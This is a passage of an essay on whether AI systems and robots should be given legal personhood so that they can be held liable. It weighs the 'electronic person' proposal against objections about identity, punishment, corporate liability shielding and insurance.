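A more radical proposal is to make the machine itself liable. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, and the Law Commission's paper raises legal personality for some AI systems as a possible future option. Legal personality doesn't require feelings. The law already treats companies as persons, which lets them own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI system with this status could hold money or insurance, and a victim would have one obvious defendant instead of having to work out which of seven organisations made the mistake.

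The first practical objection is that it's unclear what would count as the person. Asaro asks whether each running copy of a program would be a separate legal subject or whether all the copies together would be one. If a million copies of a software agent are running and one commits fraud, it isn't clear who should pay, or whether a ban should apply to the other 999,999. It's also unclear how to punish the agent. A company has directors who can go to prison and shareholders who don't want to lose money. A software agent has neither, unless we count the people behind it.

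Personhood could also protect those people from liability. Suppose a delivery company registers each of its 1,000 robots as a legal person with $100,000 in assets, and one of them causes a $2 million injury. If the robot alone is liable, the victim is left $1.9 million short while the company keeps its profits. If the law makes the company pay the rest, the victim is no better off than if the company had been directly liable. Requiring the company to carry insurance would give the victim the same single source of compensation without creating a new kind of legal person.

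For now, the objections to legal personhood seem stronger. They might be weaker for a system that ran for years with no identifiable owner, since there would be nobody else to sue, but lawmakers could instead forbid anyone to release such a system. Legal personhood also wouldn't fill the gap Sparrow described, because he thinks a machine could deserve punishment only if its suffering mattered morally, and if it did, we would have to worry about sending it to war.
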